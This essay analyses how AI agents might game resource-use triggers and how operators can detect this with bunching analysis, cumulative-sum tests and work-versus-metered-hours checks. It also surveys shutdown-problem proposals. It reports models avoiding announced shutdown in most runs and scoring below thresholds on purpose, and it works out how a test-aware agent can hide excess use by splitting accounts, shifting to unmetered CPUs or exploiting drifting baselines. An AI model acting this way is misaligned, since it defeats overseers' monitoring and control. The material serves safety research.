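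Some resource use can't be attributed to a single agent. Suppose a shared server needs 20 GPU-hours a day to keep running and 2 more for each job, and ten agents send it one job each. If the operator counts only the hours each job added toward its agent's total, the 20 hours appear in no agent's total. Dividing all 40 hours equally gives each agent a share of 4, but that share rises to 12 if only two agents use the server that day. Equal division suits an operator who wants every hour counted, but it is less fair to the agents, which can hit their limits because others didn't use the server.

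### What a cluster below the limit can show

Where links are missing, the operator can look for traces in the usage record. Economists do something similar with tax returns. They estimate how many people would have reported each income if there were no tax threshold, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the data on either side of the range around the threshold and extending it across that range. The excess mass is how many more people report incomes just below the threshold than the curve predicts.

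Suppose the limit is 100 hours a day and the curve predicts 8 accounts in each one-hour band of daily use near it. That makes 40 accounts between 95 and 100 hours, but the record shows 160, an excess of 120. If those extra accounts came from just above the limit, at 8 per hour they would fill a range of 15 hours. The limit therefore seems to have held back accounts that would otherwise have used as much as 115 hours a day.

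Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, used this approach to estimate how strongly Americans respond to income tax rates. At a kink in the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for people with low earnings, he found clear bunching only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion can explain this pattern.

*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studied income tax in Pakistan, where people who crossed into a higher bracket paid the higher rate on their whole income. These jumps in tax, called notches, led people to cluster just below each threshold and left fewer people just above it. Anyone in a certain range above a notch could have more take-home pay and more leisure by earning slightly less, so the people who remain in that range show how many fail to respond. About 90 per cent of wage earners in those ranges remained there, which implies that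 bunching among wage earners would have been ten times as large without the frictions that kept them from responding. A hard cap on GPU-hours removes the evidence above the threshold, because no account can go past the cap.

*Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) explains that bunching at a notch can identify how strongly people respond, but bunching at a kink cannot do so by itself. More basically, a cluster is evidence of a response only if the distribution would otherwise have been smooth, as *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* points out. A cluster at 98 GPU-hours, for example, might appear only because a popular job happens to use that much.

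The operator can check whether the limit caused the cluster by comparing usage with a reference distribution, such as usage from before the limit existed. The operator can also move the limit. If it is lowered to 80 and the cluster moves to 80, the limit is the cause. Kleven and Waseem had such a test in a 2008 reform that in effect removed the notches for wage earners. The clusters and gaps at the old thresholds then disappeared.

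But even when the limit certainly caused a cluster of readings, we can't tell from the cluster whether agents gamed the limit or complied with it. The example agent's account reads 100 whether the agent stops there, runs three more accounts, or does another 178 GPU-hours' worth of work on CPUs. The limit has changed the reading in all three cases, so telling them apart requires a second measurement that covers more of the footprint.

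Kleven and Waseem also had third-party reports of wage earners' wages. By comparing the clusters in taxable income with those in the reported wages, they estimated that about two-thirds of the response was a real change in earnings. The rest was presumably a change in what people declared. They also found that people relabelled income. Pakistan charged much higher rates to anyone who got more than half of their income from self-employment, and taxpayers clustered just below half. The example agent does much the same when it moves work from GPUs to CPUs.

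For an AI system, the second measurement could be the amount of work it finishes. If its account shows 100 GPU-hours but it has completed work that takes others 278, it has either found a better method or used another source of computing.

### Adding up small excesses

A cluster is visible only across many readings. To watch one account over time, an operator can use a cumulative-sum test, which, unlike a decaying budget, counts only use above the normal level. Suppose an account normally uses 80 GPU-hours a day. If x(d) is its use on day d, the operator keeps a running sum

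C(d) = max(0, C(d − 1) + x(d) − 80 − 5)

and raises an alarm when C reaches 40. The 5 is an allowance, which lets the sum drain away when use is close to normal. The zero in the formula prevents the account from building up credit during a quiet month.

If use rises to 90 and stays there, the sum grows by 5 a day and sets off the alarm when it reaches 40 on day 8, although no single day has reached 100. Steady use of 95 sets off the alarm on day 4. At 86 the alarm takes 40 days, and at 85 it never sounds.

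*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a text on industrial quality control, recommends setting the allowance to half the increase that the operator wants to catch quickly. That increase is 10 here, so the allowance is 5. The chapter compares the cumulative sum test with a simpler chart that reacts only to single readings more than three standard deviations from normal. In that comparison, the cumulative sum test has an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alarm level of five standard deviations.

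| Average number of readings before an alarm | Cumulative sum | Single readings |
|---|---|---|
| When nothing has changed | 465 | 370 |
| After a shift of one standard deviation | 10 | 44 |
| After a shift of three standard deviations | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum is much better at finding small, lasting increases and slightly worse at finding large ones, so factories often run both. The chapter also describes restarting the sum at half the alarm level, instead of zero, as a precaution after a stop. If the problem is still there, the test catches it after about 6 readings instead of 10, with only slightly more false alarms.

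### The excess that a known test still allows

A system that knows the test can use 85 hours every day without ever setting it off. It can also use up most of the 40 once. Since C is never less than the total of x(d) − 85, a system that keeps C below 40 for T days keeps its excess over normal use below

5T + 40.

This bound has the same form as the one for a token bucket. In 30 days the system can hide almost 190 hours, while a daily limit of 100 hours on its own would let it add 600 hours to its normal use. The operator should keep the daily limit as well, because an account whose sum is at zero could otherwise use almost 125 hours in one day.

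The amount of excess use that goes undetected is also a good way to compare triggers. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed ranking detectors by how much damage an undetected attacker can do at the same rate of false alarms. The false alarm rates have to match because an operator could otherwise make any detector look good by setting it to go off constantly.

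In the example, suppose honest use is normally distributed with a mean of 80 hours and a standard deviation of 10. Testing only for increases gives about half as many false alarms as the chapter's test, or one in 930 days. Every test in the next table is set to that rate, and the last two alarm levels come from a standard approximation. The table assumes the system can control its readings exactly.

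| Test | Alarm level | Undetected excess per day in the long run | Undetected excess in a year | Day on which steady use of 90 sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single day's use | 111 | 31 | 11,200 | Never |
| Cumulative sum, allowance 5 | 50 | 5 | 1,875 | 10 |
| Cumulative sum, allowance 2.5 | 84 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 12 |
| Cumulative sum, no allowance | 293 | 0 | 293 | 30 |

The cumulative sum reduces the hidden excess to less than a fifth of what a test of single days allows. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion for machines with faulty or manipulated sensors. It compares a cumulative sum with a chi-squared test, which judges each reading separately. In its analysis, the chi-squared test would need a false-alarm rate of 63 per cent to limit hidden deviations as well as the cumulative sum does.

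The last row looks best over a year, but that result depends on knowing normal use exactly. If honest use rises by one hour a day, the sum drifts upwards and sets off the alarm within about ten months. Without a daily limit, the test can also miss a burst of almost 293 hours. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) notes that an operator who insists on few false alarms needs a high alarm level, which an attacker who knows the test can exploit.

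The operator can also make the test ineffective by updating its baseline. Suppose the operator recalculates normal use every month from the latest readings. The system could use 85 hours a day in the first month, 90 in the second, and reach the daily limit of 100 in the fourth, because each month's use becomes the new normal. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it goes out of date as legitimate work changes.

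An agent can hide more excess use by splitting it across accounts. If the operator tests 100 accounts separately, the agent can hide 5 hours a day in each, or 500 in all. If the operator can link the accounts and test their total, the ups and downs of honest use partly cancel. The total has a standard deviation of 100 hours if the accounts vary independently, so the agent can hide only 50 hours a day, a tenth as much. These figures exclude unmetered use, which the test cannot detect.

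At one false alarm per account every 930 days, an operator with 1,000 accounts would get about one a day. If ten of those accounts moved to 90 hours and stayed there, the operator would see ten genuine alarms and about 32 false ones over the first 30 days. Real use falls on weekends and rises before deadlines, so the true rate of false alarms could be higher.

If every alarm stopped an agent, about three-quarters of that month's stops would affect accounts whose use had not changed. If every alarm led to an inspection, the operator would look through the work of 32 customers for no reason. It takes less effort to first compare each account's finished work with its metered hours, which needs only two totals per account. The operator can then stop or inspect only the accounts where the two disagree.

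## Changing what the system wants from the trigger

Comparing finished work with metered hours may catch an agent that evades its limit, but the agent still has the same reason to try. The argument that an agent will game a trigger has three premises:

- The agent optimises hard, searching widely for the plan that scores highest on its objective.
- It ranks being stopped below continuing.
- It has an unblocked option, meaning a way of gaming the threshold that gains more than it costs.

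If all three premises hold, the agent will take such an option. Pooled limits, allowlists and better meters are ways to try to make the third premise false, and an operator who relies on bans has to keep up with the agent's search for the nearest unblocked strategy. Developers can also try to build an agent for which the first or second premise is false.

### Why an agent would avoid a stop

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. The first shows that, under some seemingly mild conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The second suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third shows that a patient agent will accept losses now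 to influence the button later, and that a more patient agent will accept larger losses.

The amount the example agent would give up to avoid a stop rises quickly as it values future earnings more. Suppose the stop would end a project that earns it 150 a day and has no end date. If the agent values each day's earnings at 0.9 times the previous day's, it would give up as much as 1,350 today to avoid the stop. At 0.99, it would give up as much as 14,850.

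Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem leaves out what an agent learns from a request to stop. An agent that cares about people would treat an urgent request as evidence that continuing is dangerous, and might then prefer to stop. This helps less with an automatic trigger, because an agent that sees a reading of 101 GPU-hours learns only that it has passed a number someone chose in advance.

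Thorstad also reviews experiments by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models, in which the three most capable avoided an announced shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent or less for two of the three, and to 72 per cent for the other. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by giving clearer instructions. So whether the second premise holds for a model can depend on its instructions. In other tests, models have sometimes scored below a threshold after testers told them crossing it would have unwelcome consequences.

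### Interruptions that leave no lesson

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid situations where its operator overrides it. Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if it does not learn to do this. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a version in which the agent, despite the interruptions, must learn a policy that would eventually earn as much reward as possible if nobody interrupted it again.

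Q-learning, a standard learning method, has this property if the agent explores enough. It estimates a situation's value from the best action available there, even if the operator forces a different one. A related method called Sarsa uses the action actually taken, so forced idleness lowers its estimate.

Suppose software makes the example agent sit idle until midnight once an account passes 100 GPU-hours, and each extra account lowers its reward by 1 a day. Using 400 hours on one account would earn 200 without the interruption but earns only 150 with it. Splitting the work across four accounts earns 197. A Sarsa agent learns to compare 150 with 197, so it splits its work. A Q-learning agent compares 200 with 197, so it keeps trying to use 400 hours on one account and is interrupted at 100 every day.

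The Q-learning agent also has no reason to time its work around midnight or to move it to CPUs, which cost more for the same work. This removes the incentive for all three kinds of evasion, as long as evasion costs something. If accounts are free, the two plans tie at 200, and a small error in the agent's estimates could lead it to split its work.

The method restricts how the agent can be trained. The agent needs some days without interruption to learn what the 101st hour is worth, so Orseau and Armstrong's scheme raises the chance of interruption only gradually. The interruption must also replace the agent's actions without ending the run, because even a Q-learning agent can learn that no reward follows the end of a run. Q-learning's way of updating estimates doesn't stop an agent that reads the rule from planning around it. Developers often train language-model agents with policy-gradient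 methods, which lack the property because they learn from the actions the agent actually took.

Indifference is meant to achieve the same result by changing the reward. When a stop occurs, the designer gives the agent exactly as much reward as it loses from the stop. The example agent loses 50 a day when held at 100 hours, so restoring that 50 removes its reason to avoid the stop without giving it a reason to seek one.

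But the right compensating reward depends on how valuable the work is. If the work becomes twice as valuable, the agent would use 1,600 hours without a limit and loses 450 by stopping at 100, so a reward of 50 is too small and the agent gains by evading the limit again. If the work becomes half as valuable, the agent would use only 100 hours without a limit, so it will start a 101st just to receive the 50. Designers could recalculate the reward from an estimate of what the agent would otherwise have gained, but they would have to train that estimate to be accurate in every situation. With the right reward, indifference closes the same routes as safe interruptibility, again only if the agent loses something by evading, but the agent still has no reason to repair a broken trigger.

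### Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

Indifference is fragile because a slight improvement to either of two equally good options breaks the tie. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving agents incomplete preferences to avoid this. Such an agent might choose at random between X and Y, and also between X and an improved version of Y, while always choosing the improved Y over the original. No single scale of value can represent those choices, because X would have to be worth the same as both versions of Y.

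POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but never between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Such an agent behaves as if it were certain that it can't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment.

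Under one possible rule, the meter updates at midnight, and a reading above 100 ends the example agent's 30-day project. Each extra account again costs 1 a day.

| Plan | Value per day while running | Likely length | Likely total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours on one account | 150 | 30 days | 4,500 |
| 400 hours over four accounts | 197 | 30 days | 5,910 |
| 400 hours on one account | 200 | 1 day | 200 |

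An ordinary optimiser splits its work. A POST-agent chooses the last plan, because that plan is best for any given length. This holds as long as the trigger has some chance of failing, so that every length is possible under every plan. The trigger then ends the project on the first night. The agent has no reason to give anything up to get round the stop, whether through accounts, timing or CPUs, but it also has no reason to stay under the limit.

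This works only if the response is a shutdown. If the provider refuses the 101st hour and the agent carries on the next day, the length of the trajectory doesn't change. The agent then prefers 197 to 150 as usual, so it opens the accounts. POST therefore doesn't close any of the three routes under a cap or a throttle.

To train a POST-agent, designers reduce its reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, and they prevent it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. Its best policy is then to choose the length at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to simple learning agents and language models. In grid worlds where agents collected coins and could press a button to prolong the game, the trained agents scored close to the maximum for randomising between lengths and for collecting coins within each length.

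Thorstad points out that the second score hides a drawback. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent prolongs the game and collects 100. An agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5, yet both get a perfect score because each is compared with the best possible result for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. An operator with a lifetime budget of 3,000 GPU-hours would notice the difference, because a POST-agent using 400 GPU-hours a day would be shut down after seven and a half days.

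Someone could also exploit an agent's incomplete preferences by offering it a series of trades that leaves it worse off, and this might give the agent a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Training would then also have to teach the agent to do this.

### An agent that wants to be stopped

Designers can also reverse the second premise. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model by Martin and colleagues in which every situation brings a negative reward except shutdown, which brings zero. The agent's best policy is therefore to shut down as soon as possible, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

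*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) adds a way to get work out of an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. The agent's environment prevents shutdown until it completes tasks for people or develops a dangerous ability. For example, designers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack its codes. An agent that learned to hack would use the skill to open the safe and shut itself down. The forum proposal for a self-shutdown AI relied on the same kind of goal.

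This goal avoids the problem of Bostrom's paperclip agent, which keeps gathering resources to check that it has succeeded. An agent that has shut down can't check anything, but it may still gather resources beforehand to make sure that the shutdown works. Goldstein and Robinson also warn that an agent seeking only a temporary shutdown may first protect itself against a permanent one. The example rule imposes a temporary stop, since the account works again at midnight.

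One of their suggested definitions of shutdown gives an agent the goal of making its computing use fall below a threshold. This definition is unsuitable for a footprint rule. If a meter misses some of that use, the agent could achieve its final goal through threshold gaming, by moving work to resources the meter doesn't cover.

Rewarding an agent during training for pressing a shutdown button might teach it to value the press itself, and it could then disable the shutdown to keep pressing. Another objection is that an agent that wants to be shut down might manipulate people into switching it off, or behave badly until they do. Goldstein and Robinson argue that manipulation is a less serious problem than it seems.

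### Conitzer's two sandboxes

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea into a failsafe that designers can add to other safety methods. The AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal, if it can't achieve the first, is to help people with their tasks. A weak AI would do useful work because it has no way to shut itself down, while one with worrying abilities would use them to do so.

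The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments) and talks to people through a narrow interface, such as text messages. The inner sandbox is just strong enough that an escape would begin to worry the designers. The outer sandbox is as hard and slow to escape as they can make it. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits between the two, and the AI's instructions say that pressing it is the preferred way to stop.

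Every dangerous ability should give the AI an easy way out of the inner sandbox. For example, designers could set up a public website that opens the sandbox, or shuts the AI down directly, as soon as anyone visits. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could stop by visiting the site. If the designers worry about manipulation, they could add puzzles about what other people are thinking. Solving the puzzles should be easier than manipulating the people at the other end of the interface.

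Without these precautions, Conitzer notes, an AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, create other AIs to make sure it stays off, or spend time preparing the world for its plan. Even the wording of the goal is delicate. An AI that wants only to press the button might find a way to press it without shutting down, while one that wants only to shut down might ignore the button and do something worse. He suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down. He also lists ways the finished design could fail:

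- The designers may overlook a dangerous ability or make the inner sandbox too strong, so that the AI can manipulate people but can't reach the button.
- After a shutdown, people may restart the AI with a stronger inner sandbox, and keep doing so as competitors take larger risks.
- The AI may develop other goals, such as preserving itself, or conclude that it should help similar AIs shut down before it does.
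- Training may have taught it to finish every objective, so that it postpones the shutdown until it has completed the secondary one.
- People may come to depend on an AI that then finds a way to switch itself off. To reduce this risk, Conitzer prefers puzzles that an AI solves either at once or never.
- The AI may waste its time looking for a way out. He thinks designers can arrange things so that it soon pays to give up and work.

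Conitzer also sketches an informal theorem. It assumes that for every dangerous set of abilities, there is a lower set that meets four conditions. First, any AI with at least the lower set can leave the inner sandbox. Second, developers will finish testing such an AI before they try anything more powerful. Third, that AI will leave and press the button immediately. Fourth, developers will then stop building stronger ones. If all four hold, nobody builds an AI with the dangerous abilities. Conitzer presents these as strong assumptions that show where the design could break. The third requires training to have instilled the intended goal, and the fourth depends on what developers do.

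### When a larger footprint brings the stop

Neither proposal concerns a limit on total resource use, and applying them to a footprint trigger is untested reasoning. Suppose the example agent's primary goal is to be stopped for good, and only the trigger can stop it. Splitting its work, spreading it over several days or moving it to CPUs would delay the stop, so it has no reason to do any of them. Instead, it rents 101 GPUs and runs them for an hour, which sets off the trigger.

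None of the three routes works any more, but the agent now gains by increasing the footprint that the operator wanted to keep small. The waste is modest with a limit of 100 GPU-hours, but with a lifetime budget of 3,000, the agent would use all 3,000. If the limit counted copies, the agent would create copies until it exceeded the limit, and some of them might keep running after it stopped. If the meter updated only at midnight, the agent would have a reason to go far over the limit, in case the reading was too low.

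The stop therefore has to be quick, and the agent must be able to reach it without doing harm. An ordinary button meets both conditions, but the agent would press it before doing any work. Conitzer's design suggests putting the button behind a test that only an agent with too large a footprint can pass. For example, the operator could set new calculations every midnight that take 150 GPU-hours and whose answers unlock the button. An agent with only 100 GPU-hours a day would fail and turn to its secondary goal. An agent that added CPUs to do 278 GPU-hours' worth of work would pass, even if the CPUs were unmetered.

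In Douceur's resource tests, a party with a lot of computing power gains by posing as many small users. Here it gains by pooling all its resources, so the test can reveal ones the operator didn't know to look for. The calculations mustn't depend on luck. If they were a single random search that took 150 hours on average, an agent with 100 hours would still succeed on about 49 per cent of days.

The test also gives the agent a reason to acquire another 50 GPU-hours by any available means, including taking them from other users. The operator would need to set the test's threshold well below the level at which a footprint becomes dangerous. If extra accounts are free, the agent will pass the test on its first day and never do any work, so the design is useful only where exceeding the limit is already difficult.

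### Choosing at random among good plans

The first premise does not hold for quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016 as an alternative to agents that always choose the highest-scoring plan. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution P over plans, such as the plans that careful people would choose. It ranks those plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with each plan weighted by its probability under P.

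The formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) implies that the quantilizer chooses any plan x with probability at most P(x)/q. A limit on expected harm follows. If c(x) is the harm done by plan x and is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ [P(x)/q]c(x) = (1/q) × expected harm under P,

where Q(x) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing x. With q = 0.1, for example, it does at most ten times as much harm on average as the base distribution. The designers don't need to know which plans are harmful.

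In the base distribution for the next table, one plan in a thousand splits 400 GPU-hours across four free accounts. The rest use one account and are equally likely to use any amount from 0 to 100 GPU-hours.

| q | Average net value | Chance of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 108 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 155 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 200 | 100% |

With q at 0.1, the agent gets nearly all the value available within the limit and still rarely splits. But the bound applies to each choice separately, so an agent that chooses afresh every day has about a 63 per cent chance of splitting at least once in 100 days.

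The same bound covers time-shifting and unmeasured resources. Each of the three routes remains possible unless the base distribution P gives it zero probability, but it is at most 1/q times as likely as under P. The bound also protects against routes the operator has never thought of, provided they are rare in P.

Developers therefore need a base distribution they can trust, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where one would come from. A model trained to imitate records of earlier agents that had learned to split their work will often split its own work from the start. Further training that strongly rewards high scores could also undo the limit on optimisation.

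*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects methods that limit optimisation because they would reduce performance too much. This loss looks small in the example because good plans are common in P. If only one plan in a million solved the task, the agent would need a q of about one in a million to find one reliably, and the bound on harm would be a million times the base level.

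### An agent with a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that still optimises hard, but only for the reward in its current episode. The agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a disconnected computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text and enters its rewards.

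BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until all the rewards for the episode are fixed. If someone presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. Any money, computing resources or power that BoMAI gained outside would come too late to raise its reward.

A one-day horizon would stop the example agent from making investments that take longer than a day to recover their cost. If a second account costs 100 to open and then adds 32.8 a day, an agent with a 30-day project gains about 885 from opening it, while an agent that counts only today's results would lose about 67. The one-day agent also has no reason to save money, stockpile accounts or store half-finished calculations for tomorrow. However, it would still open free accounts and use CPUs today, because both raise today's score.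 BoMAI relies on its sealed room and disconnected computer to block those two routes.

The safety proof depends on what BoMAI learns about its situation. An advanced agent might suspect that its true reward is a number in the computer's memory, which someone could alter after the operator leaves. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into getting the number changed. To discourage this belief, Cohen and colleagues penalise models of the world that need more memory during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model linking the episode's rewards to its later effects on the outside world needs more memory than the true model. With a strong enough penalty, BoMAI will very probably end up planning only with models that contain no such link.

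The proof covers long-run behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons to expect good behaviour earlier. BoMAI is impossible to build, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. They also note that it would try to give answers that convince the operator, even if the answers were wrong.

Developers can still use the short horizon in practical training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes training that ignores outcomes beyond a fixed horizon, so an agent gets no reward for elaborate plans that produce results only after it. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which language-model agents trained this way, with an overseer's approval as part of the reward, avoided multi-step ways of cheating on their tasks. The overseer can approve steps that prepare for later work, which lets the agent contribute to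 projects longer than its horizon. Under a footprint rule, the overseer would have to withhold approval from steps that acquire accounts or computing the agent doesn't need that day.
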